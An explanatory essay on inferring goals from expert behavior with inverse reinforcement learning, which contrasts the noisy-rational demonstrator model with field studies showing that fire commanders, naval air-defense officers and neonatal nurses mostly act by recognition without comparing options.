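# What naturalistic decision research implies for inferring goals from expert behavior

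## Inferring goals from behavior and deciding by recognition

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. Naturalistic decision research studies how experienced people make decisions in real working conditions, such as at fires, in command posts and on hospital wards. Researchers in the two fields seldom cite each other, but their subjects overlap. People who use IRL usually assume that a skilled person chooses approximately the best action available. Field researchers who studied fire commanders, military officers and clinicians report that these experts mostly recognize the kind of situation they are in and do the first workable thing that comes to mind, without comparing alternatives. If that is right, an observer who assumes that an expert preferred the chosen action to the alternatives may be inferring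 goals from a comparison the expert never made.

### Reward functions and demonstrators

A reward function represents someone's goals by assigning numerical scores to outcomes or actions, with higher scores for outcomes that person considers better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and a computer program learns by trial and error to get the highest total score it can. The reward function for chess is easy to write because a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) recounts how programs that practiced against themselves with that score came to beat the best human players. Most tasks have no such obvious score. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out that the reward function is not trivial to write even for a robot that has to fit a peg into a hole using camera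 images.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Ng and Russell worked with Markov decision processes, in which the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. They first characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, is optimal. They then gave three algorithms for picking one of these reward functions. Two require knowing the whole policy, and the third covers the more realistic case in which the observer has only a finite set of trajectories, each a single run of states and actions.

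Many reward functions fit the same behavior, so the hard part was choosing one. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, since no action is then worse than any other. As a rule of thumb, Ng and Russell preferred the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

Engineers can also train a machine to copy a person's actions without inferring goals, which is called imitation learning. This is simpler and doesn't require assuming that the person acts well, but a copy gives little guidance in situations that nobody demonstrated. A machine with the right reward function can work out what to do there. The largest published application of inferring rewards from behavior that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers estimated travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend routes, improving route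 quality by 16 to 24 percent. Dynamic discrete choice, a related field in economics, uses much the same formulas. Economists have used it, for example, to predict how Danes would respond to car taxes with little precedent in Denmark.

An observer can't infer goals from behavior alone. Suppose the observer watches someone, the demonstrator, lose a game of chess in ten moves. She may have wanted to win and played badly, or she may have been letting a child win and played rather well. Because the same moves fit both explanations, the observer also needs a demonstrator model, which is an assumed rule linking the demonstrator's goals to her actions. Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally. Others have assumed different rules, but every observer who infers goals from behavior relies on some demonstrator model, even if it is unstated.

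### The noisy-rational rule

Perfect optimality is a brittle assumption. One slip by the demonstrator, and her true reward function no longer fits the data. Many researchers therefore use a softer rule, the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its reward:

P(a) = exp(β·r(a)) / Σ exp(β·r(b))

or, more briefly, P(a) is proportional to exp(β·r(a)). The sum in the denominator runs over every option b in the choice set, meaning the options the observer assumes the demonstrator chose from. The number β is the rationality coefficient. It fixes how reliably the demonstrator takes better actions over worse ones.

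Suppose a fire officer can attack a house fire from inside or from outside, and that by her own goals the inside attack is worth 3 and the outside attack 2. With β at 0.5, she goes inside about 62 percent of the time. With β at 5, she goes inside more than 99 percent of the time. These probabilities depend only on β times the gap between the rewards, so doubling all the rewards and halving β would leave them unchanged.

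An observer who does not know the officer's goals has to reason in the other direction, from her action to her preferences. He starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that inside is better by one point or that outside is better by one point. The officer goes inside. The observer applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed action under it and then rescaling. If he believes β is 5, he ends up more than 99 percent sure that she prefers the inside attack. If he believes β is 0.5, he ends up only 62 percent sure, and he would have to see her go inside ten times in a row to be as confident as one observation made him with β at 5. The difference comes entirely from his assumption about β, because the observed action is the same.

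Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that much of reward learning fits this one formula. They treat demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and switching a robot off as approximately rational choices from a set of options. They note that as β approaches infinity, each choice becomes a constraint that the chosen option's reward must be at least as high as that of every other option in the set.

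Much depends on what "every other option" includes. When an experimenter shows someone two trajectories and asks which is better, the choice set is known. For a demonstration, Jeon and colleagues take the choice set to be all the trajectories the person could have produced. They see an advantage in this, since the observer can rely on the demonstrator to search a set too large to write out. They also see a danger, since the observer never sees the set and may get it wrong and infer a worse reward function.

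### Deciding by recognition

Naturalistic decision research took shape in the 1980s, with early funding from the U.S. Army Research Institute, which had found laboratory research on decisions of little use to soldiers. The psychologist Gary Klein did much of the early work. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) describes a laboratory tradition in which researchers give novices ample time, stable conditions and a stated goal, and measure how far they fall short of a calculated optimum. Field researchers watch or interview experts who work under time pressure, with poor information and unclear goals. Because such tasks have no agreed right answer, field researchers treat the experts' own strategies as the standard.

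Two of those differences matter for inferring goals. In the laboratory, the experimenter supplies the goal, so the observer doesn't need to infer it. In the field, the observer knows neither the goal nor the best action, so they cannot independently check how close to optimal the expert came.

Lipshitz (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, reviewed nine models from the young field of naturalistic decision research and found no unified theory, but he found agreement that a person's assessment of the situation is critical to what they decide. The best known of the nine, Klein's recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, came from interviews with fire commanders, who rarely reported comparing options. According to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), published by ShadowBox Training, a firm that teaches the skills involved, the first chief began his interview by saying,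 "I don't make decisions." The researchers therefore had to identify decisions without relying on the commanders to recognize them as such. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) defined a decision point as a moment when another action was possible, whether or not the commander had seen the alternative.

The expert notices cues, such as the color of the smoke or how much a roof gives underfoot, and matches them to a prototype, a remembered type of situation. The prototype is seldom a memory of one particular fire. Klein and colleagues had expected commanders to reason from specific past cases but found that hardly any did. After hundreds of house fires, their memories of individual ones seemed to have merged.

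The match gives the decision maker four things: the cues worth watching, expectations about what will happen next, plausible goals, and a typical action. Klein's chapter in the volume describes a commander who arrives at a four-story apartment building with a reported fire in the basement. He finds flames climbing a laundry chute and, having seen no smoke from the street, judges it to be a vertical shaft fire that has just started. The cue to watch is therefore how far up the shaft the fire has gone. He expects his crews to be able to get above it in time. The goal is to put it out before it gets out of control, and the action is to send hoses to the first and second floors.

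Experts also use their expectations to check their reading of a situation. The crews reported that the fire had already passed the second floor, and the commander, back at the front of the building, saw smoke coming from under the eaves. He dropped his first reading and concluded that the whole building was going up in flames. His goal changed to search and rescue, and he called a second alarm. Sometimes the expert cannot tell at the outset what kind of situation it is. Klein reports that people then try to build a story that explains the cues, and may compare one story with another, though this is a comparison of diagnoses rather than actions.

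In the simplest case, the expert carries out the typical action at once. If he has a little time, he first runs a mental simulation, imagining the action step by step in the current situation. If it works, he goes ahead. If he sees a flaw, he tries to modify the action, and if he can't fix it, he rejects the action and turns to the next most typical one. Klein's chapter describes the staff at a forest fire who planned to move crews along a key road. Someone noticed that a slight shift in the wind could bring the fire across it. The others agreed, so they closed the road and switched to a less convenient one. By Klein's account, they never compared the merits of the two roads.

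### Satisficing, and where the first option comes from

The stopping rule in this procedure is older than the RPD model. Herbert Simon called it satisficing, which means taking the first option found that is good enough instead of seeking the best. His Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes a person who has to search for alternatives, has some aspiration as to how good an alternative to find, and stops searching on finding one that meets it. This aspiration level is the acceptance threshold. Simon thought that aspirations rise where good alternatives are plentiful and fall where they are scarce.

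In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon imagines someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. She would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but offers may come in one at a time, and she may have to answer each before she hears the next. An onlooker who sees her take $16,000 can infer that her threshold was no higher than that, but not that she doesn't care about getting $9,000 more.

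In the same paper Simon distinguished the alternatives objectively open to a person from the smaller set that the person "considers." The options that actually come to mind may differ from those an observer would list. Simon's example was chess. He estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a game allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, and found that by looking only for clearly winning positions he could cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100. In his account, the player starts by tentatively selecting a move based on a very rough idea of where it might lead. Simon does not explain how the player comes to select that move from all the legal ones.

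Klein and colleagues wrote that their RPD model is consistent with satisficing, but that Simon had not explained how a person could count on finding a workable option without generating all the possible ones. If ideas arrived more or less at random, someone who stopped early would often stop at a poor one, or go through many failures first. The model attributes this ability to experience. A prototype includes typical actions, ordered from most to least typical, so a seasoned commander's first idea is usually workable and he loses little by stopping there. This is an empirical claim about experts that could be false for a given trade or person, and nobody should expect it to hold for novices.

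### The conflict and four answers to it

An observer who uses the noisy-rational model and sees the forest fire staff move their crews to the less convenient road would infer that they put safety above convenience. He would be right, because they considered the first road and rejected it as dangerous. But if his choice set includes all possible routes, he would also rate every other road lower, as though the staff had rejected each one for a reason, when in fact they stopped looking once they found the second. A satisficing demonstrator's choice shows directly that the chosen option met her threshold and that any she tried earlier did not, but it shows little or nothing about options that never came to mind. An observer who misses this has a misspecified model, one that does not match how the person decides, and may mistake the order in which options came to mind for a preference. This conclusion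 follows from combining Klein's account with that of Jeon and colleagues, though neither draws it.

One view is that the field findings invalidate inferring goals from expert behavior. Experts do not compare actions by their rewards, so a reward function recovered by assuming that they do is an artifact of that assumption. The opposing view is that the noisy-rational model can still summarize behavior. It need not describe how people think as long as it correctly predicts which actions people with given goals tend to take, and trained recognition may well produce good actions. Jeon and colleagues derive the model's formula for an agent they call satisficing, but they use the term differently from Simon, to mean an agent whose choices are close to the best on average.

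One can also accept that the usual demonstrator model is wrong and still infer goals from behavior by modeling the procedure experts actually use, including its prototypes, threshold and one-at-a-time search. The remaining position is that no demonstrator model is enough if the observer only watches, so the observer must also ask experts what they were trying to achieve and what else they had considered. These two positions are compatible, since Klein and colleagues learned that there was a procedure to model by asking experts.

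## Fire commanders who act without comparing options

The view that recognition breaks the inference rests on the factual claim that when an expert appears to an onlooker to choose one action over another, the expert usually has only one action in mind. The founding evidence comes from interviews with fire officers that Klein and colleagues carried out in 1985 and published in 1988. They had expected commanders short of time to compare just two options instead of many, a hypothesis they considered radical, but found that commanders usually considered only one.

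### The 1985 interviews

The researchers interviewed 26 officers from seven fire departments. The officers averaged 23 years of service, and all had at least 12. In sessions of about two hours, they described 32 incidents, nearly all fires, that had tested them as commanders or were otherwise unusual.

Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, prefer hard cases that go well only because the person in charge is experienced. Experts handle routine work so automatically that they can say little about it, and a wholly unfamiliar problem turns them into novices. The interview technique that grew out of the 1985 study is called the critical decision method. The officer first tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible. The interviewer then draws up a timeline and goes back through it, asking at each decision point what the officer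 could see and hear, what he was trying to achieve, what else he considered, and what someone with less experience might have done.

A moment counted as a decision point as long as another action was possible. When an officer could not think of one, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes they suggested an action themselves. They identified 156 decision points, about five per incident, and sorted them by how the officer had chosen his action. He either recognized the situation and knew what to do, deliberated by consciously comparing options, or had no ready response and had to construct one.

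| How the officer settled on an action | Pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Deliberation | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Construction | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Recognition accounts for 127 of the decisions, or 81 percent. In three of these, the officer recalled a particular past incident. One officer, for example, saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered another that had fallen, and had the crowd moved back. In the rest, the officer matched the situation to a prototype. More than one option came up at only 28 decision points, and the officers reported weighing one option against another at only 16. Klein and colleagues classed 18 decisions as deliberated and do not explain the discrepancy. They also looked for cases in which somebody gave the commander a set of options to choose from, as laboratory experimenters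 usually do, and found none.

The officers estimated that 122 of the 156 decisions took less than a minute each. (One published table gives 132, but its figures do not add up, and 122 matches the 78 percent given in the text.) These estimates leave out the time spent sizing up the situation, which the researchers came to regard as often the most important part of the decision.

Even the officers who deliberated compared little. One had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, and chose a hand ladder over climbing the remains of the staircase because the ladder was safer. Another, worried that leaking gas would set nearby houses alight, came to an empty house and considered whether to break in or look for a key. He decided not to break in because he did not want the public to think of firefighters as "ax-wielding morons." Outside the pumping station fire, officers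 who deliberated typically decided based on one overriding consideration, such as safety or time, and did not look for further options.

### A fire nobody recognized, and one that felt wrong

The pumping station fire was so large that the researchers counted it as three incidents. In midwinter, a tank at an oil and gas complex ruptured and ignited. The site had no water and very little foam. Companies from six small towns responded, and none of their officers had seen anything like it. After two days without progress, they stopped for the third day to plan. "Our heads were like stone," the commander said. Containing the fire took a week, and much of the credit went to consultants who had experience with fires that size and saw at once what to do.

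The officers there deliberated at 8 of 22 decision points, compared with 10 of 134 in all the other incidents. (The paper's text gives the deliberated share as roughly 59 percent, which its own table does not support.) Without this fire, the share of decisions made by recognition rises from 81 to 87 percent. The higher rate of deliberation fits the RPD model, which predicts it for people without a suitable prototype. But this is only one fire, and it differed from the others in more than the officers' inexperience. They had hours for some decisions, and they did almost all of their deliberating in groups, where people have to put options into words to argue about them. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the deliberation may have come from the group setting.

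Experience can also prompt an action when a situation fails to match what the commander expects. A captain led his crew into a burning house, found flames toward the back and turned a hose on them. The water did not have the effect he expected, and the room was unusually hot and quiet. He had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and shortly afterward the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement beneath them. The captain credited a sixth sense. The researchers attributed his decision to noticing that the heat, noise and effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do in a house fire.

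An onlooker would correctly infer from the order to leave that the captain put his crew's lives above the house, but would find it harder to infer how strongly he did so. The captain did not know about the basement, so he could not have weighed the real danger of staying against leaving. An observer who later learned where the fire was, and assumed the captain had known too, might conclude that he keeps his crew inside until the floor is about to give way.

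### Shortcuts that still compare

Even if the commanders did no elaborate analysis, they could still have used some quick way of comparing options. Klein and colleagues considered three rules of this general kind from the research literature.

In lexicographic choice, a person ranks the considerations by importance and takes the option that does best on the first, turning to the second only if there is no clear winner. In elimination by aspects, proposed by the psychologist Amos Tversky, the person drops every option that fails a test on the first consideration, then tests the rest on the second, and continues until one is left. Someone who uses conjunctive standards sets a minimum for every consideration, examines options one at a time, and rejects any that miss even one minimum.

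The first two rules need a set of options to start from, and the commanders rarely had one. Elimination by aspects is also poorly suited to emergencies because it stops when one option is left, even if that option would fail the next test, and a person who thinks of a new option has to start again. Conjunctive standards come closer to what the commanders did, because the rule is a form of satisficing that takes options one at a time. But it doesn't explain the quality of the first option, which the researchers also saw as a problem with Simon's account. The commanders also judged whether the situation as a whole fitted the prototype, rather than going down a list of standards. An officer at a highway overpass rescue considered four ideas in less than a minute without comparing any two of them.

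Which description is right matters a good deal for inferring goals. Under lexicographic choice or elimination by aspects, the chosen option was better than the alternatives on something the person cared about, so an observer who assumes a comparison is basically right but wrong about the details. Under one-at-a-time search, the chosen option only had to be good enough.

### How far to trust the officers' accounts

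All of this evidence depends on people's accounts of their own thinking, some given years later. About a third of the incidents were less than three months old, and another third were more than three years old. The captain's basement fire had happened ten years earlier, and the researchers published two versions of it in the same document. In the main text, the crew gets out and the floor collapses within a minute. In the appendix, the captain stays behind because he thinks one of his men is missing, and jumps out of a window as the floor of the next room collapses. The two versions agree on the heat, the quiet and the order to leave, which are the details that matter for the RPD model, but the other details are clearly unreliable.

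The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson raised a difficulty besides memory in 1977, when they argued that people often cannot report accurately on their own mental processes. Klein and colleagues answer that Nisbett and Wilson encouraged people to speculate about their motives, while their own interviewers asked officers to reconstruct what they were seeing, hearing and thinking at a particular moment, and never simply asked why.

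The interview method also gives good reason to doubt that the officers were telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear. The interviewers first probed for deliberation and calculation, and asked the officers to describe their decisions some other way only when they found neither. An officer who wanted to please could easily have agreed that he had weighed the alternative the interviewer had just mentioned, but the officers firmly insisted that they had not.

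An unconscious comparison is harder to rule out. Klein concedes in his chapter in *Decision Making in Action* that he cannot do so, and argues that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks one took place. He gives three reasons for doubting it: people probably can't carry out an analysis in less than a minute, the commanders forcefully denied comparing options, and the strategy they described made more sense. The argument from time is weaker than it looks, because the officers reached five of their ten deliberated decisions in less than a minute, excluding the pumping station fire. Although that is too short for a full analysis, it is enough time to compare two simple options, such as a ladder and a ruined staircase.

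The officers' denials that they compared options may also be unreliable. Klein and MacGregor found it especially hard to get experts to report the cues they had used when they acted by recognition, because these cues were less accessible to consciousness. If so, an expert might also compare options without noticing, and his not reporting a comparison is limited evidence that he made none. The interviews do support the claim that the officers seldom compared options consciously. The researchers did not claim much more than this in 1988, when they wrote that the interviews had helped them generate hypotheses but were not firm evidence for their model.

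Other objections concern the counting. The researchers did not formally check whether two people coding the same incident independently would agree, and relied on colleagues to read and criticize each analysis. They also chose unusual incidents, which they argue worked against their finding because difficult incidents should involve more deliberation than usual. That is plausible for whole incidents, but many of the decision points within them were routine, and Klein writes in his chapter that the count included trivial decisions.

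The 81 percent also depends on what the analysts counted as a decision point, and they could supply alternatives that had occurred to nobody at the scene. Analysts who looked harder for alternatives would probably have found more decision points and a higher rate of recognition. But an observer using IRL does much the same thing when listing the options a demonstrator could have taken. The interviewers also asked the commanders which of those options they had considered, and the commanders usually said only the one they took.

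### Novices and forest fires

Two later studies used stricter definitions and found less recognition. In 1987 Roberta Calderwood, Beth Crandall and Klein compared experienced fire commanders with relatively inexperienced ones, leaving out routine decisions. According to Klein's chapter, the experts relied on recognition at 58 percent of 48 decision points and the novices at 46 percent of 33. The RPD model predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few decisions, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in four. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, add that the commanders compared options at fewer than 12.5 percent of the decision points. When they deliberated, they more often considered what kind of situation they were in than what to do.

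Taynor and colleagues studied 17 senior managers of forest fires, who had a median of 24 years' experience. Two observers lived with the firefighting teams for eight days while fires burned more than 25,000 acres. The researchers expected less use of recognition than in city firefighting, because the managers had more time and had to coordinate many more people. They examined 110 decision points and coded separately how the manager had read the situation and how he had settled on an action. In a trial on 18 of these, two independent coders agreed 94 percent of the time about the action and 89 percent about whether the manager had read the situation by recognition.

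The managers relied on recognition both to diagnose the situation and to choose an action at 51 percent of the decision points. The 1985 figure of about 80 percent is not directly comparable, because it included cases where an officer hesitated between two diagnoses but then knew what to do. The managers compared actions at 45 percent of the decision points, which matters more for inferring goals. They did so for 38 percent of decisions within their own jobs, such as where to place a fire line, and for 61 percent of organizational decisions, which depended on how other people would react. For example, the commander for the whole area had to divide the fires among teams, knowing that where he drew the boundaries would affect their national priority and therefore how many crews he could get.

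Taynor and colleagues attribute the difference to expertise. These men had risen through the ranks by fighting fires and had taken on organizational matters later. Another possible explanation is that organizational decisions are likely to involve disputes between interested parties and pressure to justify the decision, however experienced the person making it. Klein's chapter lists both among the conditions that favor analysis.

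Even in their own jobs, though, the forest fire managers compared actions far more often than the city commanders had. The median decision took between five minutes and an hour. One crew leader, after bringing his people to safety along a creek, learned that they could get back to camp by going farther down the creek or up a steep ridge. He weighed the time and effort each route would take and picked one. An observer would be right to treat this as a choice between two routes.

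The forest fire study also provides a rough check on memory. The observers asked about some decisions during the fire, usually within two days, and about others three or five months later. The experts described an immediate recognition followed by an automatic action in 38 percent of the decisions discussed on site and 23 percent of those discussed later. The difference may be due to chance, or to people remembering their more important decisions. But if delay did distort the accounts, it made the experts sound more deliberate than they had been, whereas a critic of the 1985 interviews would suspect the opposite. In *Protocol Analysis of Expert/Novice Command Decision Making during Simulated Fire Ground Incidents*, Calderwood, Crandall and Baynes avoided the delay by collecting verbal reports from professional firefighters while they played the part of commander. This method relies less on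 memory but still depends on what people can say about their own thinking.

### What would follow for inferring goals

None of these researchers discusses reward functions, but the consequence of their findings for the noisy-rational model is easy to work out. Suppose the officers' accounts are accurate, and apply the formula to the options a commander actually considered. If there was only one, the sum in the denominator has a single term, identical to the numerator:

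P(a) = exp(β·r(a)) / exp(β·r(a)) = 1

The action has probability 1 whatever its reward r(a) is. It is therefore equally likely under every hypothesis about the commander's goals, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it doesn't change the observer's beliefs about those goals. Any information about them has to come from elsewhere, such as why that action came to mind or the fact that the commander found it acceptable.

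In the earlier example of the officer who attacks a fire from inside, an observer who assumed β was 5 became more than 99 percent sure that she preferred this to attacking from outside. If the outside attack never crossed her mind, he has inferred a strong preference from a choice she made without comparing the two. Assuming a lower β would make him more cautious but would not fix the problem, because if she considers only one option, she chooses it with probability 1 whatever β is. Watching her do the same thing at ten more fires would not help either, because his confidence would grow each time, though he might only be seeing that similar fires bring the same action to mind.

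One of the 1985 interviews comes close to this example. An officer at a house fire sent a crew inside with a hose and never considered attacking from the back. When the interviewers raised that option, he explained that water from the back would push the fire farther into the house, though it might be the right approach if the house was empty or not worth saving. An observer who inferred that he preferred the inside attack would therefore have been correct. But he did not compare the two options during the fire, so an observer who used his action to estimate how much risk to his crew he would accept to save the house would be measuring a trade-off he had not made.

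The commanders did have goals. After the crew leader in the forest got his people down to the creek, he looked at them and, without deliberating, ordered them to clear the brush. He wanted to keep them too busy to become alarmed and to make room for fire shelters in case the flames reached them. He could state both purposes afterward, but an onlooker would have had trouble telling from the order alone that he had more than one.

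The standard method has a real comparison to work from when an expert did compare actions, as the forest fire managers did at nearly half of their decision points. But an observer who only watches cannot easily tell which decisions involved a comparison. Speed is a poor guide, because half of the deliberated decisions outside the pumping station fire took less than a minute, as did most of the decisions in which the commander considered only one option.

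## How far the finding holds in military command and clinical work

Fire commanders can see, hear and feel much of what they need to know, and they often learn within minutes whether an action has worked. People who watch screens, follow detailed orders or rarely find out what became of a patient might decide differently. If they usually compare their options, the case against inferring goals from expert behavior would apply to few experts. Researchers have looked for the firefighters' way of deciding in several such jobs, including naval air defense and emergency medicine.

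### Air defense on AEGIS cruisers

AEGIS cruisers are U.S. Navy ships that can track and fire on many aircraft at once. Officers in the ship's combat information center follow aircraft on screens, identify them, and decide whether to warn them, ready weapons or fire. In *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) used the critical decision method to interview 31 experienced AEGIS personnel. The interviews yielded accounts of 14 incidents, in which the researchers identified 183 decisions.

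In 103 of these, the officers had to decide what was happening, for example whether an approaching aircraft was hostile. They settled all 103 either by feature matching (comparing what they observed with patterns they already knew) or by building a story to explain the evidence. The other 80 decisions were about what to do. Kaempf and colleagues report that the officers generated 95 percent of their courses of action by recognition and compared options in 5 percent of these decisions, which would be about four.

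Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) designed a display for these officers and, in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, gave a more detailed breakdown of the same research. Feature matching made up 87 percent of situation assessment, and story building 12 percent. The officers chose 94 percent of their actions by recognizing which tactic applied under the rules of engagement, the orders on when a ship may use force. For the other 6 percent, they used a more general strategy drawn from past experience. Kaempf and colleagues report that the officers chose about the same small share of actions by comparing options, so it is unclear how many real comparisons there were, though there were few on either account.

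A fire commander learns the typical action for a situation largely from his own experience, but a naval officer may take it from a rulebook. Lipshitz summarizes the work of Jens Rasmussen, who studied people operating complex automated systems. In what Rasmussen called rule-based behavior, a person recognizes the kind of situation and applies a rule learned from experience or formal training. If an officer sends a warning exactly when the rules call for one, an observer may therefore learn more about the rule writers' priorities than about the officer's. That may be enough if the observer wants to know how the Navy wants its ships defended.

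The AEGIS study is not an independent check on the fire study, because Klein co-authored an earlier report from the project and the interviewers used a technique that had grown out of the fire interviews. Morrison and colleagues also mention that researchers recorded what naval teams said to one another during simulated missions, and again found mostly feature matching, typically followed by the selection of a planned response. These recordings do not depend on anyone's memory, but they would not show an officer silently weighing two planned responses.

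Evidence from the Army is thinner. Klein's 1993 report *Naturalistic Decision Making* lists tank platoon leaders among the groups in which researchers had verified the RPD model. According to Klein's chapter in *Decision Making in Action*, the platoon leaders relied on recognition at 42 percent of 55 decision points, but they were cadets in their first ten days of training. The low figure fits the model's prediction that beginners deliberate more, but it isn't evidence about experienced tank commanders. The coders also classed a decision as analytical if there was any sign that someone had contrasted two options, even if he didn't finish, so they may have understated recognition.

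Klein's chapter gives no figure for Army planners, although his group studied them too. Klein expected their methods to vary with the task. Planners drawing up orders need to be quick and can accept a plan that is good enough, but those predicting what the enemy will do have to look for the worst possibility. Klein warns that planners who rely on recognition for these predictions may deceive themselves.

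### Mistaking a belief for a goal

More than half of the decisions in the AEGIS incidents were about what was going on, and this matters for inferring goals whether or not officers compare actions. For example, in one of the incidents, in 1988, a cruiser was escorting an unarmed flagship through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. Klein describes how two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and began circling the end of their runway, coming closer to the ships on each circuit. They switched on their search radars, and then the lead plane locked on to one of the ships with its missile-targeting radar. This counted as a hostile act, and the commander would have been justified in firing.

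He held his fire because he did not believe the planes would attack. The F-4s had flown in plain view and left their radars on even while heading away from him. He also knew that the Iranians had trouble maintaining these radars and normally used them as little as possible. He tried to imagine a pilot who meant to attack behaving this way, and could not. The behavior made sense if the pilots were trying to harass him. He broke the radar locks, sent warnings by radio and decided how close he would let the planes come before he fired. The planes eventually flew off.

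Klein says that once the commander had judged the pilots' intent, his response was fairly obvious. He does not go on to ask what someone could infer about the commander's goals, but a simple calculation shows the difficulty. Let p be the probability that the F-4s will attack, L the harm of losing a ship, and C the harm of shooting down a plane that was not going to attack. If the other outcomes cost nothing, holding fire is the better choice when p·L is less than (1 − p)·C, which is the same as

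C/L > p/(1 − p)

An observer who knows about the radar lock but not about the maintenance problems might put p at 0.5. The right-hand side is then 1, so he concludes that C is greater than L, and that this commander would rather lose a ship than shoot down pilots who are only harassing him. But if the commander himself put p at 0.05, holding fire shows only that C is more than a nineteenth of L. He could think losing a ship ten times worse than a mistaken shot and still hold fire. The observer would then have mistaken the effect of the commander's belief about the pilots for evidence of unusual priorities.

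The commander did not make this calculation, and Klein calls such formal analysis irrelevant to what the commander was trying to do. But the observer would have made the same mistake about a commander who calculated everything. This difficulty is therefore separate from the one about options that never came to mind. To avoid it, the observer needs to know what the expert believed. Looking at the same screens would not be enough, because none on the cruiser would have shown that Iranian crews were short of working radars.

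Two disasters in the Persian Gulf show how badly inferring goals from behavior could go wrong. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996) recount in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* that the commander of the USS Stark did not fire on an approaching aircraft because he believed it was no threat, and members of his crew died. The commander of the USS Vincennes fired on an aircraft he believed was a threat, but it was an Iranian airliner, and everyone on board was killed. An observer who assumed that both men knew what they were facing would conclude that the first cared little for his crew and that the second cared little for civilians.

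Klein lists the evidence available to the crew of the Vincennes. They had picked up an identification signal from an F-14 fighter, probably one on the ground at the airfield the airliner had just left. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late, into the middle of a battle between the cruiser and Iranian gunboats. It was off the center line of its air corridor and did not answer radio warnings. Several of the crew announced that it was descending toward them, but it was climbing. Klein thinks the commander probably tried to build a story in which the plane was an airliner and found too much that he could not explain. This account of the commander's reasoning is Klein's reconstruction, but the belief that the plane was hostile does not depend on it.

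Even an observer with all the instrument data could reasonably reach a different belief from the officer's. Hutchins and colleagues write that an officer would use about twelve variables to identify an aircraft and judge its intent, and that two or three of them alone are seldom enough. Officers generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are more suspicious of one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between. The pilot of a low-flying aircraft that slows down may be trying to get better targeting information, or may have a harmless reason.

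Errors in simulated missions provide similar evidence. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, give preliminary results for ten teams in a mock-up of an AEGIS combat information center. Expert observers recorded 148 errors. The largest category, with 33, was losing the tactical picture, meaning the team no longer had a correct view of who was where. The observers recorded only nine failures to respond as the rules of engagement required. In one scenario, team members repeatedly gave the track number of a neutral aircraft when they meant a hostile one, including when they gave orders. Someone who took those orders literally would think the team wanted to act against the neutral aircraft.

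Some actions are also meant to gather information. Hutchins and Kowalski suggest that a commander could turn his ship to see whether an approaching aircraft turned with it, though only one team did. A commander can also aim his fire-control radar at an aircraft to provoke its pilot into revealing his intentions. A few teams used the radar this way, but mostly as a first step toward firing. An observer who saw only the radar come on could not tell whether the commander wanted to shoot or was looking for a reason not to.

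Morrison and colleagues come closest to an experiment on this problem, although they were testing equipment. Eight expert teams each worked through two scenarios with their usual displays and two with a prototype that showed more clearly what an aircraft had been doing. With the prototype, the teams identified more of the critical aircraft early and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. The officers probably did not care more about defending their ship when they had the prototype, but an observer who did not know the equipment had changed could have inferred that they did. Better information may not explain the whole difference, because the designers also meant the display to remind officers which planned responses were due.

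### What nurses and doctors notice

Clinicians present the same difficulty, and some of them cannot say what they have noticed. Klein describes a study in which Beth Crandall and Roberta Calderwood interviewed nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could often tell that a baby was developing an infection before blood tests showed anything wrong. Some of the babies weighed only a few pounds, and starting antibiotics early could save their lives. When asked how they recognized the infections, the nurses credited experience or intuition. Crandall and Calderwood then went through particular cases with them and identified the cues they had used, some of which had never appeared in the medical or nursing literature. The head of the unit asked Crandall to come back and teach these cues to the same nurses who had supplied them.

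Klein does not report what share of decisions were made by recognition, and the study was about diagnosis more than choosing a treatment. It matters for inferring goals because the nurses relied on cues that an observer may not have. An observer with only the baby's chart might see a nurse press for antibiotics although every test is normal. He might infer that she would rather treat many healthy babies unnecessarily than miss one infection. She may well hold that view, but her action is poor evidence for it, because she believed this baby was infected. A quick question would not have corrected the observer either, because at first the nurses could not name the cues themselves.

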